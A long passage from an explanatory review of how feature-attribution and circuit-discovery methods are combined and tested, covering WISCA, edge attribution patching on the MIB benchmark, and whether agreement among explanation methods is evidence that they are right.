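The researchers then proposed a sixth function, which rescales each method's scores to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies them by a factor for the model's accuracy. For individual predictions, it also multiplies the scores by a factor for the model's confidence, $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.64 for a prediction made with 90% probability and 0.04 for one made with 60%.

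This function did best, though only slightly ahead of the arithmetic mean. It found all three rule features for the random forest on the second table, where the mean missed one, and all four for the nearest-neighbour model on the fourth table, where the mean also failed to find them all. The researchers credit the second success to the accuracy factor. But that factor is the same for every method explaining a given model, so it can't change the order of that model's features. The fourth table also has a numerical outcome and therefore no class probabilities, so the rescaling is the likelier cause.

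### WISCA against the best single method

The same researchers' follow-up, *WISCA*, drops the accuracy factor and keeps the rescaling and the confidence factor. For numerical outcomes, it reduces the scores as the prediction error grows. They tested it on six tables and added a linear model to the other five.

They also replaced the top-five check with a hit rate, which gives a rule feature in position $i$ a credit of $1/i$ and divides the total by the best possible total. With four rule features, a list that has three of them in the first three places and misses the fourth scores 0.88. If a noise feature comes first and pushes those three down one place, the score drops to 0.52.

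| Function | 2023, four tables | 2025, six tables |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | failed every test | very poor |
| Geometric mean | a few partial successes | very poor |
| Average rank | 2 of 20 tests | accurate in a few cases |
| Voting | better, but unreliable | perfect on tables 1 and 2, best on table 5 |
| Arithmetic mean | nearly perfect | good, usually behind WISCA |
| The researchers' own function | best | perfect on tables 1 to 4, best on table 6 |

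The first four tables had the same sizes and rules as in the 2023 study, so the researchers designed WISCA after seeing how similar functions performed on such tables. All of its perfect results came from these four. On the two new tables, it came second to voting once and narrowly beat it once. Neither study set aside tables for a final test, and the researchers devised the hit rate themselves. The new tables are the only fresh evidence, and WISCA had almost no advantage over voting on them, though this doesn't prove overfitting.

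The new tables are also easier than they look. Their features lie between 0 and 1, so the formula for table 5 can't go below −1. One of that table's three classes requires a value below −4, so it is always empty, and about 95% of rows fall into one of the other two. Table 6 has six classes, but its formula can produce only three of them.

Unlike the 2023 study, the 2025 study gives scores for single methods. Random forest importance and permutation importance almost always had the highest hit rates, and WISCA's rankings correlated most strongly with theirs. The researchers conclude that WISCA resembles whichever method explains each model best, but they don't claim that it beats that method.

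Part of this resemblance comes from WISCA's formula, which multiplies the scores of LIME, SHAP and the other single-prediction methods by the confidence factor, which is at most 1, and leaves the scores of the two whole-model methods unchanged. If a model typically predicts with 75% probability, the single-prediction methods count only a quarter as much. WISCA therefore gives extra weight to the two methods that happened to do best here, and would give them the same extra weight where they did badly.

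The rescaling can also hide evidence because it turns the lowest score into 0, even when that score is large and negative. The loan applicant's feature contributions, compared with the average applicant, were 2, −3 and −5, which become 1, 0.29 and 0. The short time in the job then appears to have no effect, although its effect was the largest.

A linear model's own coefficients recovered the rules about as well as WISCA did, except on table 6, where WISCA did better. Because a linear model nearly passes this test by itself, we can't use the test to tell very well which combinations are good.

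### The rule describes the data, not the model

A model may not have learned the rule that generated its data. On the second table in the 2023 study, the nearest-neighbour model had an AUC of 0.595, where 0.5 is random guessing. If it mostly relied on noise features, a faithful explanation would identify those features and fail the test. *WISCA* and its predecessor treat recovering the rule from a weak model as a success, but it could also mean that the explanation describes the data better than it describes the model.

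Random forest importance is especially likely to do this. It measures how much each feature helps a forest separate the classes, so the score for a neural network must come from a separate forest. If that forest learned from the data rather than from the network's outputs, it would find the rule even if the network had not.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that an explanation depends on the trained model, whose logic nobody knows in advance. Its test images place geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class, so it is reasonable to count any attribution to the background as an error. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines a feature's true importance by intervention. This avoids the problem as long as the intervention is on the model, but the choice of intervention then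 determines the answer.

*WISCA* includes one real dataset with a partly known answer. In a table of bicycle rentals, the total is the number of registered riders plus the number of casual riders, so both should raise the prediction. For the neural network and the gradient-boosted trees, the consensus gave casual riders a strongly negative score. *WISCA* interprets this as fewer casual riders leading to more rentals, and counts the explanation as logical.

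### Edges in a language model

The second kind of experiment tests the model itself. A language model consists of attention heads, which move information between words, and feed-forward blocks, which process it. An edge is a connection that carries the output of one part to a later part, and a circuit is a set of edges that performs a task. Attribution methods can search for circuits by treating edges as features and scoring how much each one contributes.

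One standard task is to complete a sentence such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a drink to", where the answer should be Ann. Researchers pair the sentence with a counterfactual version that replaces the second "Bob" with a third name, so that the sentence no longer indicates Ann. They measure the model's preference $m$ for the right answer over an alternative.

The most direct way to score an edge is edge activation patching. It replaces the signal on one edge with its value from the counterfactual sentence and records the change in $m$. This takes a separate run of the model for every edge, so researchers use faster approximations. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from part $u$ to part $v$ as

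$$(a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the real and counterfactual sentences, and the last term is the slope of $m$ with respect to the input of $v$. This is gradient times input with the counterfactual sentence as the baseline.

Two variants replace the single slope with an average of slopes at several steps between the sentences, as Integrated Gradients does. EAP-IG-inputs applies the steps to the vectors that represent the words, and the network computes everything that follows. EAP-IG-activations applies them directly to the internal signals, one layer at a time, which takes more runs.

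All three methods approximate the effect of patching one edge, so their mean does too. They use the same units, so the scores need no rescaling before averaging.

### Two scores for a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, keep a method's highest-scoring edges and replace the signals on all the others with their counterfactual values. They calculate how much of the model's preference the circuit $C$ retains:

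$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The empty circuit $\varnothing$ has every edge replaced. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model. The researchers compute $f$ for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and plot it against circuit size.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful edges may favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so the best value is 0. Mueller and colleagues pick the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. CMD is closer to faithfulness in the sense used here, because a circuit scores best by matching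 the full model, not by outperforming it.

### Averaging three approximations, then adding a fourth method

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) combined the three EAP methods for a competition based on this benchmark. They tried the mean, a weighted mean, the maximum and the minimum. The plain mean worked best, though they give no scores for the other three.

They also used edge pruning, which trains a mask over all the edges at once to preserve the model's behaviour with fewer edges. They started edge pruning from the EAP-IG-inputs scores, and their final entry averaged the edge pruning scores with those of the three EAP methods. The table shows CPR on the private test, whose questions the competitors couldn't see. The scores for EAP and EAP-IG-activations come from Mueller and colleagues.

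| | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.26 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| EAP-IG-inputs (the baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.84 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 1.40 |
| Mean of the three scores above | 1.66 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| Combination of the three | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
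| Combination of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

On the name task, the combination of three beat all its members on both models, even though EAP alone scored only 0.27 on Qwen. On the multiple-choice task, the combination scored 0.79, compared with 1.15 for the baseline, and barely beat its worst member. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly the same scores for the members on this task (0.85, 1.16 and 0.77).

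The combination therefore did worse than the mean of its members' scores. The guarantee for averages doesn't rule this out, because CPR, like a removal test, depends on which edges come first. The multiple-choice test has only 50 questions. The same combination scored 0.99 on a public set of 50 other questions, so a difference of 0.2 between two methods on this task may be partly chance.

Adding edge pruning raised the average CPR to 1.83, but edge pruning alone reached 1.75. About two thirds of the gain over the baseline came from edge pruning itself, and one third from averaging it with the other methods. Edge pruning was itself a combination in a sense, because it started from EAP-IG-inputs. Mondorf and colleagues report no score for edge pruning without that starting point, so how much the starting point contributed is unknown.

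The methods' scores are also on different scales. Edge pruning's mask values run from 0 to 1, and the researchers describe restoring their signs but not rescaling them. If most EAP scores are much smaller than 1, the edges the mask keeps will dominate the combined ranking, and the EAP methods will mainly affect the order of the rest.

The competition was better designed than the synthetic studies, because Mondorf and colleagues tuned edge pruning on separate validation data and had not seen the private test data. But they tuned it for each model and task to maximise CPR minus CMD, the competition's two scores, while the baseline had no comparable tuning. Some of edge pruning's lead may come from this difference in tuning.

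The combinations did not bring the circuits closer to the full model's behaviour. Average CMD was 0.03 for the baseline and the combination of all four, about 0.03 for EAP-IG-activations alone, and 0.04 for both the combination of three and edge pruning alone. The combinations' higher CPR shows that they were better at finding edges that help with the task, but it doesn't show that they explain the model more accurately.

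### What a shared target and different errors contribute

If averaging helped only by cancelling approximation errors, the exact effects from edge activation patching should score at least as well as any average of approximations. On GPT-2 they do, with a private CPR of 2.39 against 2.11 for the combination of three. But for Qwen on the name task, they score 1.20 and the combination scores 1.88. Mueller and colleagues suggest that such results arise because they ran the exact method, which is slow, on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. A higher CPR is therefore weak evidence that an average is closer to the exact effects its members approximate.

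The three EAP methods also share some errors. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes one in methods that average slopes along a path. These methods score edges while the whole input moves from the counterfactual sentence to the real one, but the test fixes the excluded edges at their counterfactual values, so the model no longer follows that path. Both EAP-IG variants have this problem, so averaging them can't remove it.

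*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested EAP and EAP-IG on 16 small transformers with known circuits. Missed edges made up 72% of EAP's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's, and the rest were wrongly added edges. Averaging the two methods would still miss the edges that both miss, but the totals don't show how many of these there are.

An average of methods that estimate the same quantity is easy to interpret, but whether it beats its best member depends on the methods' errors. Edge pruning judges edges jointly, so its errors are less likely to match those of methods that judge edges one at a time. Adding it to the combination raised the multiple-choice score from 0.79 to 1.19. However, edge pruning targets a different quantity, and it is trained to preserve the model's behaviour, which resembles the test. With only three pairs of model and task, the results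 can't show whether the gain came from different errors or from adding a method suited to the test.

### The known-circuit test

MIB also includes a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for the name task. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. EAP scores 0.73, EAP-IG-inputs 0.71 and EAP-IG-activations 0.81, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking. Exact patching scores only 0.28, which again suggests that more accurate estimates of single-edge effects need not lead to the true circuit.

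Arad and colleagues leave this column blank for all three of Mondorf and colleagues' entries, so the competition doesn't show whether the combinations recover the right edges better than EAP-IG-activations does. A good CPR doesn't settle the question because, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out, a set of edges can preserve the model's behaviour without containing the edges of the known circuit.

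*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measured how often this kind of test is wrong by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. On the transformers with known circuits, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 2.5% to 16.2% of pairs, depending on the method. On another group of tasks, the range was 13.2% to 24.4%. The test is usually right, but these error rates are large enough to matter when two methods score almost the same.

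By September 2026, a single method had overtaken the leading entries on the benchmark. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains one ranking of edges directly. Each training step chooses a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked edges, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answers. The method averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

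These averages cover more models and tasks than Mondorf and colleagues' 1.83, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Arora and colleagues also criticise CPR because very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others, and because large circuits dominate the area. Circuits with at least a fifth of the edges make up 80% of the range of sizes. On their alternative measure, which gives small circuits more weight, the method was ahead of Integrated Gradients or close behind it, depending on which parts of the model they scored.

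## When is agreement among methods evidence that they are right?

Most users can't check an explanation against a written rule or a known circuit, so they often check whether several methods agree. Agreement is strong evidence if the methods estimate the same quantity, each does better than chance, and they make mistakes independently. Attribution methods fail the last condition most often, because many share parts of their calculations.

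### An old argument and its premises

In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt argued that a result deserves more trust when several independent ways of detecting or deriving it agree. He called this robustness. The classic case is the physicist Jean Perrin's evidence for atoms, in which about a dozen unrelated experiments gave nearly the same value for Avogadro's number. Wimsatt also warned that agreement misleads when supposedly independent methods share a hidden source of error.

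In 1993, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticised biologists who trusted a conclusion because several simplified models of a population all led to it. If one of the models is true, a conclusion they all share is also true. But if all of them are false, the shared conclusion may come from an assumption they have in common. Users of attribution methods are in a similar position, since they rarely know that any of their methods is right about a given prediction.

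The premise that the methods estimate the same quantity often fails too. For the model $3a + b$ at the input (1, 4), the gradient and the contributions compared with the average input both rank $a$ first, and each is exactly right about its own quantity. But a user who concluded from their agreement that $a$ contributed more than $b$ compared with an all-zeros input would be wrong, because those contributions are 3 for $a$ and 4 for $b$.

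Whether each method appears to beat chance depends on the test. All six methods that Rieger and Hansen tried on ImageNet beat a random choice of image segments on all five networks, and all but LIME also beat an edge detector that used no information about the network. However, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Hooker and others in which gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings. That study retrained the network each time it removed parts of the images, so that the gaps were no longer unlike its training data.

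### Two methods and ten features

Suppose a prediction depends on ten features, and each of two methods ranks the most important one first 70% of the time. When a method is wrong, its top feature is one of the other nine, chosen at random.

If the errors are independent, both methods are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases. They name the same wrong feature in 9 × (0.3/9)² = 1% of cases. They therefore agree in 50% of cases and are right in 98% of those. The table shows how this last figure changes with the assumptions.

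| Assumption | How often the methods agree | How often the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, spread over nine wrong features | 50% | 98% |
| Independent errors, always on the same wrong feature | 58% | 84% |
| One method copies the other | 100% | 70% |
| A shared artefact misleads both 20% of the time | 81% | 75% |
| Independent errors, but each method is right only 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |

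In the fourth row, an artefact (a false signal produced by the methods themselves) makes both methods name the same wrong feature in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, each method is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the other. Each is therefore still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). A user who measured only each method's accuracy couldn't tell this situation from the first row, but here agreement raises the probability of a right answer by only five percentage points.

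Adding more methods makes the problem of a shared artefact worse. If ten methods are all susceptible to the artefact and all ten agree, their answer is right only 51% of the time. This is because ten methods that are each right 87.5% of the time are seldom all right together, whereas the artefact misleads all ten at once. In this example, a single dissenting method would be reassuring, because it would show that the artefact was absent.

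### Different names for the same calculation

Some methods always agree because they are the same calculation. LRP-0, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, divides each unit's share of the output among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed. A near-identical rule adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this second rule is equivalent to multiplying each feature's value by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of each unit's output to its input replaces the unit's slope.

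For a rectifier, that ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. LRP-0 is therefore the same as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are rectifiers (a ReLU network).

DeepLIFT's rescale rule uses a similar ratio, the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. If the baseline is zero and the network has no bias terms (constants that units add to their inputs), every unit is zero at the baseline. The ratio is then the same as before, so DeepLIFT also matches gradient times input. Integrated Gradients does too, because halving the input of such a network halves its output, and the slope stays constant from zero to the input.

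A network with a single rectifier shows the equivalence and how a bias term affects it. The inputs are $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and the baseline is zero.

| | max(0, 2a − b), output 3 | max(0, 2a − b − 2), output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (4, −1) | (4, −1) |
| LRP-0 | (4, −1) | (4, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (4, −1) | (4/3, −1/3) |
| Integrated Gradients | (4, −1) | (4/3, −1/3) |

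The four methods give the same attributions when there is no bias. Adding the bias splits them into two pairs that disagree, and only the DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients attributions still add up to the output. All four rank $a$ first in both cases, so a user who compared only rankings would miss the disagreement.

Other researchers have reached the same results in different ways. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes LRP and gradient times input as essentially the same method for ReLU networks. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that DeepLIFT's rescale rule matches Integrated Gradients within each layer. Across many layers the match is only approximate, but Ancona and colleagues found it close in most of their experiments. The main exceptions were recurrent networks that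 multiply signals together.

Vascotto and colleagues combined DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Given these results, combining the three was close to using a single method if the networks used rectifiers and the methods used a zero baseline.

### What makes methods agree in practice

Neely and colleagues compared five attribution methods on two language models, a BiLSTM (an older recurrent design) and DistilBERT (a small transformer), using 500 examples from each of five text datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the lowest and highest averages over the five datasets.

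| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, which builds on it | 0.65 to 0.97 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, which builds on it | 0.58 to 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.22 to 0.81 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to approximate SHAP values, yet their rankings on DistilBERT were almost unrelated. Each agreed far better with the method whose code it reuses. In these experiments, shared calculations predicted agreement better than a shared aim did. Excluding those two code-sharing pairs, the average correlation among the five methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT.

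In a more extreme case, *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) found that DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of exactly 1 on all four datasets with a recurrent model, so running the second method added no information.

Related methods can also make the same errors. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compared six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Roughly a tenth of the tokens that three related gradient methods ranked in their top four were punctuation. Nearly every example contains two full stops, so the model is unlikely to use them to choose an answer. Kamp and colleagues suspect that these methods find the right region of the sentence but not the exact word. If so, agreement among the three that a full stop mattered would be weak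 evidence that the model relied on it.

### Should a method lose credit for disagreeing?

In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights, which control how a language model combines information from different words, are poor explanations, partly because they correlated weakly with gradient-based scores. Other researchers then used agreement with established methods to test new ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, raised three objections to this practice.

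There are three problems with testing an attribution method by its rank correlation with established methods. First, the established methods hardly agree with one another, so they can't serve as a standard. Second, rank correlation can be close to zero for explanations that look alike. In one film review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average correlation was 0.01 because the methods ordered the unimportant words differently. Third, the test assumes that there is one ideal ranking, when many rankings may each capture part of what the model does. Neely and colleagues conclude that, without a known answer, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar.

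The second objection is to the measure of agreement, and it is easy to address. Jukić and colleagues give an example in which two methods score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" at least 0.8 and no other word more than 0.06, but they rank the other six words in opposite orders. Kendall's correlation is −0.43, while the ordinary correlation between the scores (Pearson's) is 0.99. With Pearson's measure, agreement rose in nearly all their comparisons, though on DistilBERT it was still often below 0.3.

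Jukić and colleagues reject the third objection. They argue that a trained model can have only one true importance ranking for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. The loan applicant is a counterexample, because the slopes and both sets of contributions were exact but ranked the features differently. Their argument works only after the user has chosen a target quantity.

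In 2021, Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests instead of agreement. In 2022, they also suggested having people judge whether explanations match human intuition for the task. These judgments measure plausibility, but explanations of a model that relies on a shortcut should look wrong to people.

Kamp and colleagues defend a weaker use of agreement, on the principle that a finding is more likely to be correct when researchers confirm it by different means. If one method disagrees with the majority, either side could be wrong, but they consider the majority more likely to be faithful. On this basis they speculate that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were among the less faithful methods in their study, since these two agreed with the others about as little as randomly shuffled scores did. They add that some methods correlate by design and that a representative group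 of methods is hard to assemble.

That caveat can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three methods, each right 70% of the time, name feature A, and a fourth, right 80% of the time, names feature B, again out of ten. If the three are independent, A is almost certainly right. If they are effectively the same method, B has a 55% chance of being right and A only 32%. The majority view is also weak evidence in Kamp and colleagues' experiment, because the two most similar methods, SHAP and LIME, both work by altering the input. The researchers didn't measure faithfulness, so the study doesn't show whether the outliers were the ones that were wrong.

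Agreement is not a reliable sign of an easy or trustworthy prediction either. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues concluded from five medical abstracts that explanations agree more when the model is more certain. But Jukić and colleagues, using complete test sets, found less agreement on examples the model had learned easily than on ambiguous ones.

### Training a model until its explanations agree

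Researchers can also produce agreement by changing the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) introduced PEAR, which adds a penalty to the usual training objective. The penalty grows as the gradient and Integrated Gradients explanations of a prediction become less similar. It combines Pearson's correlation between the two methods' scores with the correlation between their ranks. A setting from 0 to 1 determines how much weight agreement gets relative to accuracy.

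One study trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets, with a penalty for disagreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. With the penalty's weight set to 0.5, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ordered the same way rose from 87% to 96% on housing data. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty. On electricity data, training for higher agreement reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the networks stayed more accurate than a linear model at every weight.

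The networks also became more nearly linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues had expected this, because the simplest way to make the slope at the input match the average slope along a path is to have the same slope everywhere. But linearity can't fully explain the improved agreement, because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the networks about as linear and barely improved agreement.

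Agreement is evidence that methods are right only if it would be less likely when they are wrong. PEAR trains for agreement directly, so a high score afterwards is expected whether or not the methods are right. Methods can also agree when they are wrong. In the manipulated networks that Rieger and Hansen describe, a false explanation carried over to every method tested. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not set out to mislead the methods, but their agreement scores alone can't show whether training produced a simpler model that many methods explain correctly or a model that misleads all of them in the same way.

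One test was to add columns of random numbers to the data and check how often the explanations ranked one among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened 11.8% of the time with normal training and 9.1% with PEAR, compared with more than 98% for random rankings. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, PEAR reduced the rate from 43.1% to less than 1%.

These results are good evidence that the explanations had not become meaningless. They are weaker evidence that the explanations improved, because a trained network may use a random column. The fall for SmoothGrad could mean that the new network ignored those columns, in which case both explanations may have been faithful. The test also can't show whether the methods order the useful features correctly.

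PEAR's practical benefit is that the choice of attribution method matters less for the new model. But the explanations describe only that model, so their agreement is not evidence about the network it replaces.

### Does discounting disputed features help?

If agreement is a good sign of correctness, giving less weight to features on which the methods disagree should make an average more faithful. Comparing AGG-Var with AGG-Mean tests this indirectly, because AGG-Mean is the plain average and AGG-Var is the same average with less weight on pixels where the methods disagree.

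The discount made little difference. AGG-Var was at most half a point ahead on Rieger and Hansen's removal test. Decker and colleagues measured the infidelity of both (lower is better).

| Network | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.661 | 2.675 |
| ResNet18 | 2.928 | 2.945 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.479 | 0.481 |
| DeiT | 0.449 | 0.447 |
| SwinT | 0.377 | 0.381 |

AGG-Var was slightly worse on four of the five networks. On the ROAD removal test with a ResNet18, the two tied when 10% and 20% of the pixels were removed.

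However, this is a weak test of whether agreement is evidence of correctness. Rieger and Hansen used a large constant, which kept the discount for disagreement small. The discount also depends on the absolute spread of the scores, which tends to be larger for important pixels. If two methods give one pixel 0.8 and 0.6 and another 0.08 and 0.06, they disagree by the same proportion on both, but AGG-Var discounts the first more because its spread is ten times as large.

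A direct test would compare features with the same average score but different levels of agreement, remove each one, and measure the change in the output. If agreement is evidence, removing the features with higher agreement should change the output more. Neither Rieger and Hansen nor Decker and colleagues ran this comparison. The studies by Neely, Kamp, Jukić and their colleagues measured agreement but did not relate it to faithfulness feature by feature.

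Planted shortcuts would be a good setting for such a test. Sarpong and Commey describe inserting a telltale word into the training text, verifying that the model relies on it, and checking whether attribution methods rank it near the top. One could then count how often the methods agree on the planted word and how often they agree on something else. Jukić and colleagues note that this approach gives the right answer only for the inserted words.

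Any such result would hold only for the group of methods tested. Decker and colleagues warn that a weakness shared by all the methods may also compromise their combination, so they recommend using a diverse group.

### When does disagreement signal an error?

Under Sarpong and Commey's protocol, a disagreement is substantive only if the methods explain the same output and features, use the same baseline, fill in absent features the same way, and differ by more than their approximation errors.

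It is easy to overlook that two methods are explaining different outputs of the same model. An image network, for example, may compute a raw score for each class and then turn the scores into probabilities. A feature that adds 2 to the score for "cat" and 5 to the score for "dog" supports "cat" if the method explains the raw score, but counts against "cat" if it explains the probability.

Whether methods agree depends just as much on the choice of features. Kamp and colleagues studied 1,963 two-word phrases such as "the ships". The gradient put the noun among its top four tokens in 99% of them, and in nearly half of those cases gradient times input selected "the". The two methods then agree on the phrase even though they select different words in it.

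Comparing phrases instead of words raised average agreement from 0.61 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is total disagreement, but it raised chance agreement by about as much. Shuffling each method's scores gave averages of about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases, so the methods' actual agreement exceeded chance by only about 0.03 in both cases.

Approximation error can also affect how much a disagreement means. If KernelSHAP's scores vary by 0.05 between runs, a gap of 0.02 between two features is too small to rank them reliably. Measuring the error can show which method is causing the disagreement. Gradient times input is a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, so adding steps shows how much error came from using a single gradient.

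The disagreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on DistilBERT may well reflect real error. If both estimate SHAP values for the same output and baseline, their nearly unrelated rankings can't both be accurate. Some of the gap may instead arise because Grad-SHAP averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, and this average can differ from the Shapley value when features interact. Runs with larger budgets would help separate the two explanations.

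A disagreement can pass all these checks even when neither method is wrong. For $x_1^2x_2$, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value differ even with the same baseline and exact calculation, because they divide the joint effect differently. Sarpong and Commey's conditions for an informative disagreement also include a shared path, but their protocol omits this condition.

When exact versions of these two methods share a baseline and still disagree, at least some features must interact in the model between the baseline and the input. Averaging the two attributions would lose that information.
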